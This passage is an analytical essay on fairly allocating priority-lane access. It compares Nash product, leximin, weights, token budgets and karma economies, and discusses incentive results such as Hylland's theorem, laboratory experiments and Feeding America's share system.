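Suppose there is such evidence. Type A users have a chronic illness that makes every journey in ordinary traffic painful, and 20 accurately measures their benefit from the priority lane, on the same scale as type B's 3 and 1. Maximizing the long-run Nash product still gives them access on only a quarter of days, because every day is bad for them and none stands out. Moving one slot from a rushed type B user to a type A user would add 20 units of benefit and take away 3, but this difference doesn't affect the Nash allocation.

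This is the strongest objection to using the product for urgency. Ignoring scale can be justified when nobody can tell 2 from 20, but not when the type A users have medical certificates.

Switching to leximin doesn't necessarily help type A users. Applied to gains, it cut their access to 6.5 per cent of days. The result is different if we apply it to how much people suffer from being in ordinary traffic. A type A user's average suffering is then 20(1 − a), and a type B user's is 2 − 3b. Even with every slot, type A users suffer 10 on average while type B users suffer 2, so leximin gives type A users every slot. With the original numbers, both measures gave the same allocation because each type's average suffering without the lane was 2. An operator who wants to help the worst-off therefore needs to know who is worse off without the lane, as well as how much each slot helps.

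The first way to repair the Nash product is to use priority weights. Elokda and colleagues' weights can favour emergency carers, and Hall and colleagues suggest that they can also reflect how many people each recipient represents. If type A users have a weight of w and type B users have a weight of 1, type A users get a share w/(w + 1) of the slots:

| Weight of type A | Days type A gets in | Days type B gets in |
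|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 45.5% | 4.5% |

A weight of 1.5 happens to reproduce the original leximin allocation. With the original urgency numbers, any weight above 1.5 in a weighted sum would give type A everything, whereas in the product the shares change gradually and type B users always keep some access. The theory doesn't determine which weight corresponds to a tenfold difference in need. The operator has to decide how many of type B's rushed days to give up to spare someone else pain. A fixed weight also suits a permanent illness better than a broken ankle, for which she would have to raise the user's weight for a few weeks and then lower it.

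She could instead choose another benchmark, but measuring gains from each user's actual situation doesn't help, because the illness makes type A users worse off with or without a slot, and subtracting the benchmark removes that difference. Elokda and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with commuters who live further away and already have longer delays at the benchmark. The disadvantage persists unless the weights correct for it.

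Raising the benchmark does help. Suppose the operator decides that each type A user needs the lane on at least a fifth of days, and measures their gains from there. She then maximises

2(a − 0.2) × 3b

The best solution reserves the needed slots and divides the others equally, so type A users get a slot on 35 per cent of days and type B users on 15 per cent. This matches a rule that Tesfatsion (1985) calls surplus-egalitarianism in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*. The rule guarantees the ill users a minimum, which suits dialysis better than a weight does. But if they needed the lane on 60 per cent of days, no allocation would reach the benchmark, and the operator would need a different rule for rationing slots among them.

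Both repairs require the operator to know who is in need and roughly how much. She could use a public standard, such as a medical assessment, and disregard how strongly users say they want to get in. Type A's urgency of 20 might come from an illness, a strong dislike of traffic or a mistaken belief that the ordinary lanes are dangerous. An operator who thinks only illness should give people extra slots can't identify it from the number alone. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* uses survey questions to separate similar causes. Respondents are asked how to divide twelve grapefruit between Jones and Smith, who might differ in how many they need, how nutritious they think grapefruit are, or how much they like them. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, used people's ethical judgements to study how far each kind of difference could account for unequal shares.

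A public standard works best alongside the other replies. It can determine who gets a higher weight or a guaranteed minimum, and the long-run product can then determine which days each person gets in. This answers the objection to the extent that the standard covers the person's need, but it requires comparing people, which the product was supposed to avoid.

### Are equal weights a comparison?

An operator might think that giving everyone the same weight avoids comparing people. *To Travel Quickly or to Park Conveniently* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2024) adopts the Nash product for users of different types because "it makes no interpersonal comparisons". The best defence of this view treats the weights as rights. Giving everyone a weight of 1 needn't imply that they all benefit equally from the lane, just as giving everyone one vote doesn't imply that they all care equally about the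 election. This defence suits the product better than the sum, because the effect of equal weights in a sum depends on the units in which we measure each person's utility.

But the operator still has to decide in what respect people should be equal. In the same paper, suburban commuters need the highway every day and city commuters need it on half of days. On days they need it, both groups have an urgency of 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Suppose the two groups are the same size and share the priority lane, which can take a quarter of all users each day. With equal weights, each commuter gets in on a quarter of days, which covers a quarter of a suburban commuter's trips but half of a city commuter's. If the operator weights people by how often they travel, everyone gets in on a third of their trips. She can describe either policy as equal treatment, and she can't decide between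 them from the utilities alone.

Her reason for choosing equal weights also affects whether they involve a comparison of welfare. If she says that no group needs the lane more than another, she is comparing their needs. If she says that differences in need shouldn't affect access to a road, she is making a moral judgement about what people can claim from each other. If she doesn't know who needs it more, she has a reason to start with equal weights and change them when she finds out.

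Hall and colleagues recommend that designers state such reasons openly. In their solar example, they would justify equal weights by saying that owners "differ in privately known sensitivities to curtailment, and none has priority access". The first reason is about what the operator can find out, and the second is about the owners' rights. A chronically ill commuter could accept that the operator can't measure her pain exactly and still dispute that no one has priority.

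## Private urgency, honest reporting and token budgets

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator of the priority lane can see how urgent each user's trip is. In practice only the users know, and they can lie. This is a separate problem from whether urgency is comparable between people. With a perfect lie detector, the operator could confirm that every day is equally urgent for a type A user, but she still wouldn't know whether to record that urgency as 2 or 20. And even if pain in ordinary traffic were comparable between people, she would still have to find out who was in pain.

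### What a false report can gain

Suppose the operator asks users for their urgency numbers and applies each welfare function to the long-run gains those numbers imply. The population is so large that one user's report has almost no effect on anyone else.

Under the utilitarian sum, a type A user who reports 4 instead of 2 goes ahead of every rushed type B user and gets in every day instead of never. Everyone has the same reason to exaggerate. If they all report the highest number the form allows, the operator is back to choosing at random.

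Under leximin, users benefit from understating how much they gain from a slot, because people who gain less from each slot get more of them. In the original example, leximin brings everybody's gain to 0.6. A type A user who reports 1 instead of 2 seems to need a slot on 60 per cent of days to reach that level, twice as many days as if they had reported honestly. But if the operator applies leximin to how much people suffer without the lane, users again benefit from exaggerating.

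With the Nash product, a user gains nothing by multiplying all her reported urgencies by ten, but she may gain by misstating how often she is in a hurry. In the earlier variant with rarely rushed users, their urgency is 9 on one day in eight and 1 otherwise. Under the long-run product, they get in only on their urgent days. If one of them claims to be rushed on three days in eight, the operator will let her in on all of those days. Her true gain rises from 1.125 to 1.375, because she keeps her urgent days and adds a quarter of all days at an urgency of 1.

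### Hylland's theorem

A cleverer rule might seem able to use people's reports without tempting them to lie. In an unpublished paper of 1980, Aanund Hylland proved that this is impossible for a single decision among three or more options, unless we restrict what people may prefer. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof. In their version, each person reports a utility for every option, with 1 for the best and 0 for the worst, and the rule responds with a lottery over the options. It has to meet two conditions:

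1. Nobody can ever raise their own expected utility by lying, whatever the others report. Such a rule is called strategy-proof.
2. If everyone has the same favourite, the rule chooses it for certain.

The only rules that meet both conditions are random dictatorships, in which each person has a fixed chance of being the dictator and the dictator's favourite wins. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, had already reached a similar result for rules that use only people's rankings. Hylland's theorem shows that also asking how strongly people feel doesn't allow any other rule to meet both conditions.

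Putting everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the temptation to lie, as a small case shows:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's favourite | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

If the operator picks the highest total and tosses a coin to break ties, honest reports lead to the compromise, which is worth 0.4 to Ana. If Ana reports 0 for the compromise, its total drops to 0.7. A coin toss then decides between the two favourites, which gives her 0.5 on average.

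A random dictatorship avoids such lies but can miss a good compromise. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but the same second choice. The rule never chooses that second choice, even if every voter likes it almost as much as their favourite.

Elokda and colleagues point out that drawing drivers at random for the priority lane is a random dictatorship. We hardly need the theorem to predict what drivers will report if they care only about getting in themselves. If a driver can improve today's chance by reporting a higher number, and gives up nothing by doing so, every driver will report the highest number.

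### Something to lose

Charging money gives drivers a reason not to exaggerate their urgency. Suppose one place is left, and Ana would pay up to £6 for it and Ben up to £4. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ana pays £4 whether she bids £6 or £60, so exaggerating gains her nothing. Bidding less than £6 gains her nothing either, and could lose her a place that is worth more to her than its price. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this idea to more complicated choices.

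Hylland's theorem does not apply to the auction, because the auction assumes that everybody values money in the same way. If we also treat a pound as worth the same to everyone, money provides the common unit that the operator lacked, but with a bias towards richer drivers. Public resistance can also keep prices too low to work as intended. Elokda and colleagues report that Manhattan's congestion charge began in January 2025 with a peak toll of $9, although the original proposal was $15 and the theoretically best toll was higher still.

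When the allocation is repeated, drivers can give up a place the next day instead of paying money. Elokda and colleagues illustrate this with a lane that has room for half of the users on each of two days. Each user has an even chance of high or low urgency each day and gets a single token, which can be used to enter on either day. If too many users offer their tokens on the same day, the operator chooses among them at random, and those not chosen keep their tokens.

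Should a user with low urgency save her token on the first day? The worst case for saving is that nobody else uses a token that day. She could then get in for certain, while on the second day everyone will compete for half as many places. Write h for high urgency and l for low urgency. Using the token now gains l. Saving it gives her half a chance of a place whose average value is (h + l)/2, so saving is better when

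(h + l)/4 > l, that is, when h > 3l

Above this threshold, using the token on the first day only if the need is urgent is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever others do. With urgencies of 5 and 1, saving the token is worth at least 1.5, while using it is worth 1. If everyone does this, each user can expect to gain 4 over the two days, compared with 3 under random selection. Type B's urgencies of 3 and 1 are exactly at the threshold. Below it, honesty is still the best response if others are honest, but a user who expects others to save their tokens might do better by using hers at once.

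### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turn this idea into a general theorem. In one of their examples, two people vote on a question, and each may prefer either answer, weakly or strongly. When they disagree, a coin toss has to decide, because both would claim a strong preference. But if they face two questions at once, we can ask each person which one matters more to them.

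When there are many questions, each person gets a budget of reports. Someone who on average cares a lot about half of the questions must report caring a lot about exactly half. The planner then applies her chosen rule as if all the reports were true. The budget forces some false reports, because a person's strong feelings will rarely fall on exactly half of the questions, but the share of false reports shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions.

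People also have no reason to swap their reports by calling a weak preference strong and a strong one weak. A swap leaves the overall pattern of reports unchanged, so it doesn't affect what other people can expect. If it helped the person who made it, the planner could have built the same change into her rule and made that person better off without making anyone else worse off. The theorem assumes that the rule is Pareto efficient in terms of what people expect before they know their preferences, so no such improvement is possible. Reporting as honestly as the budget allows is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) had to loosen one bound in the definition of approximate honesty, but the theorem still holds.

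The result also holds when decisions come one after another, if people are patient enough. But the planner sets the budgets, so she has to know in advance how often each person feels strongly. For the priority lane, she would need to know who was type A and who was type B.

The theorem also doesn't determine which efficient rule she should choose. With the right budgets, she could use linked reports to carry out any of the three divisions of the slots from the previous section, including the one that never lets type A users in. Jackson and Sonnenschein say that their mechanisms require no interpersonal comparisons, and this is true of how the mechanisms obtain honest reports. In the voting example, though, they aim to maximise the sum of the two people's utilities, which requires someone to decide that the two scales match.

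### How a karma economy works

A karma economy doesn't require the operator to know anyone's urgency process. It uses tokens, called karma, that people can't buy or sell for money. Everybody starts with the same number, and the following steps repeat every day:

1. Each user bids some of their tokens for a place.
2. The highest bidders get in, up to the capacity of the lane.
3. Each of them pays the lowest winning bid. In some versions they pay their own bid instead.
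4. The operator collects the payments and shares them out among all users, equally or in proportion to their rights of access.

The total number of tokens never changes, so this can go on indefinitely, whereas a fixed budget would run out.

Suppose the lowest winning bid in our original example settles at 4 tokens. Each day a quarter of users pay 4 each, which comes to 1 token per user, so everyone receives 1 token a day and can afford a place on one day in four. Type B users do best by spending only on rushed days, while type A users don't mind which days they get. Their long-run gains are 0.75 and 0.5, the same as under the long-run Nash product. If type A users valued each slot at 20 instead of 2, they would bid the same way and the allocation would not change.

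Elokda and colleagues prove that this agreement holds more widely. If a condition they call Nash balance is met, an allocation that maximises the long-run Nash product is also an equilibrium of the karma economy. The operator doesn't have to calculate it or ask anyone how urgent their trip is. The proof assumes that the winning bids are stable and that users need to balance their budgets only on average. In reality, a user may run out of tokens just before an urgent day. The theorem also shows only that the equilibrium exists, not that users will find it.

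### When the balance fails

Nobody can get in on more than all of their urgent days, which limits how well the operator can serve each user. When users have equal rights, Nash balance requires this limit to constrain them all equally, in a sense that the proof makes precise. The simplest case is a lane so scarce that nobody gets in on all of their most urgent days, because then the limit constrains nobody. This is true of our original example, in which type B users get in on only half of their rushed days. The highway study also meets the condition.

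The variant with rarely rushed users violates it. These users get access on every urgent day and would gain from having more such days, whereas type A users never reach the limit.

| Allocation | Rarely rushed users | Type A users | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run Nash product | 12.5% of days, gain 1.125 | 37.5% of days, gain 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Karma equilibrium | 25% of days, gain 1.25 | 25% of days, gain 0.5 | 0.63 |

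With only one kind of place to bid for, equal incomes buy equal numbers of places. The rarely rushed users therefore spend their spare tokens on ordinary days, although maximizing the Nash product would give those places to type A. The operator couldn't reach the Nash allocation by asking for reports either, because in this case a rarely rushed user gains by claiming to be rushed more often. Elokda and colleagues give the same reason for not expecting such an allocation to be an equilibrium. They think the condition isn't very restrictive, but exactly when it holds remains an open problem.

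With several resources, a karma equilibrium might not exist. Suppose that most people want one resource and a small minority want only another, which takes few tokens to win because few others bid for it. The minority can win it every day and still receive more tokens than they spend. Their savings grow, everyone else has fewer tokens, and the winning bids keep falling. Capping the number of tokens a person may hold prevents this.

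### Tokens in the laboratory and in food banks

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* tested whether untrained people can budget tokens. The experimenters recruited 400 people online and put them in 20 groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, the computer paired people at random, told each person their own urgency for that round and asked for a bid. The higher bidder scored points equal to their urgency and gave up the tokens they had bid, which the computer shared out among the group. Everybody started with nine tokens and could hold at most 18. In half of the groups, people could bid any whole number of tokens up to their balance, and in the others they could bid only nothing or half of their tokens.

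The experiment also compared two urgency processes with the same average:

| | Frequent moderate urgency | Rare high urgency |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 5, in half of rounds | 9, in a quarter of rounds |
| Urgency otherwise | 1 | 1 |
| Best possible gain over random selection | 33% | 50% |
| Median gain of the ten groups | 5.2% | 9.1% |

All but one of the 20 groups scored more than expected from random selection. Groups in which high urgency was rare did better, although the difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold. These groups also had more to gain, and both kinds of group achieved roughly a sixth of the possible gain. Whether bidding was free or restricted made no significant difference overall.

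People's main mistake was bidding too much when their urgency was low. Training may help. Under frequent moderate urgency with free bidding, 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the online participants.

The experimenters also ranked participants by their gains and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random selection. Every tenth did better with karma except the lowest, which included many of the 23 people who had stopped playing. This doesn't show that nine in ten people gained, because someone in a given tenth with karma might have been in a different tenth under random selection. Everyone in a group had the same urgency process, and points counted equally towards everyone's pay. The experiment therefore tests how well people can save tokens for urgent rounds, not whether the result is fair between people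 with different needs.

The food banks of Feeding America, an American charity network, have used a token system for years. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* describes it, drawing on the work of the economist Canice Prendergast. Food banks bid tokens called shares for donated food, the winners pay their bids, and the system redistributes the payments at the end of each day. Food banks took part actively, and donations moved more easily to where they were wanted. According to Elokda and colleagues, food banks spend only a small part of their shares each day and save the rest for times when other donations are scarce, as the theory of karma predicts.

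Feeding America, however, doesn't give every food bank the same income. It redistributes shares according to how many clients each food bank serves, so one with twice as many clients can bid twice as much. Somebody decided that the number of clients was the right measure of a food bank's claim. The bids then determine which food each food bank gets and when.

### Equal tokens or equal treatment?

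The best argument that equal budgets avoid comparing people is that nobody in a karma economy has to make such a comparison. Ana decides whether today matters more to her than next Tuesday, Ben does the same for his own days, and the operator sees only their bids. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) similarly write in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* that urgency serves mainly to compare one person's use of the resource at different times.

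In their simulations, pairs of users compete for a resource, and most users are highly urgent 10 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the population is instead highly urgent half of the time, this group would win 68 per cent of its contests under a planner who always served the more urgent user. In the karma economy, the group wins about 44 per cent and the other users about 51 per cent. Declaring more urgent days brings no extra access, so a user gains nothing by appearing needier than she is.

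Critics can reply that the operator has chosen to equalise purchasing power instead of utility. The same simulation looks much less attractive if the frequently urgent users are patients who need dialysis. The operator avoids asking whether they are patients, but she still sets their level of access as if they were not.

Equal incomes can also be worth very different amounts to different users. Type A users gain no more from karma than from random selection, because they have no quiet days when they can save. In the highway example, a nurse whose shift starts at a fixed time must bid for the most popular interval, while a colleague with flexible hours can buy a cheaper one. Skill matters too. When half of the simulated users cared much less about the future than the rest, the patient users built up more tokens and got in more often. A small tax on large holdings removed most of this advantage,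 but using it required a judgment that the advantage was unfair.

Sharing the payments equally can mean sharing them among all users or only among those who needed the resource that day. *To Travel Quickly or to Park Conveniently* considers both rules. Suburban commuters, who need the highway every day, do better when the payments are shared only among those who needed it that day, while city commuters, who need it on only half of days, do better when they are shared among everyone. Elokda and colleagues find that sharing among everyone gives the highest Nash product in their case study. This can't show which rule is fair, because the product they use already gives each person equal weight, however often that person needs the highway.

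The operator must also decide what the tokens can buy. Elokda and colleagues prove that if heating and transport each have their own karma economy, merging the two leaves everybody at least as well off by their own preferences, as long as the merged economy has an equilibrium. This is because everyone can still buy the same share of each resource as before, and will trade one for the other only if they prefer to. But they also suggest keeping the two separate may be justified, because poorer households might damage their health by accepting cold homes in return for faster journeys. This concern resembles Scanlon's objection to the monument builder, since it gives warmth a special importance that people's own trades don't reflect.

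Both sides are right about different steps. Once people have their tokens, the economy can run without comparing anyone's utility, but deciding how many tokens each person should receive requires a judgement about their claims, even if everyone gets the same number. The operator can defend equal budgets as an equal right of access, just as she could defend equal weights in the Nash product.

If she does want to give more tokens to users with a painful illness, she can't identify them from their bids, so she would again need something like a medical assessment. And once illness brings extra tokens, users have a reason to exaggerate their symptoms.
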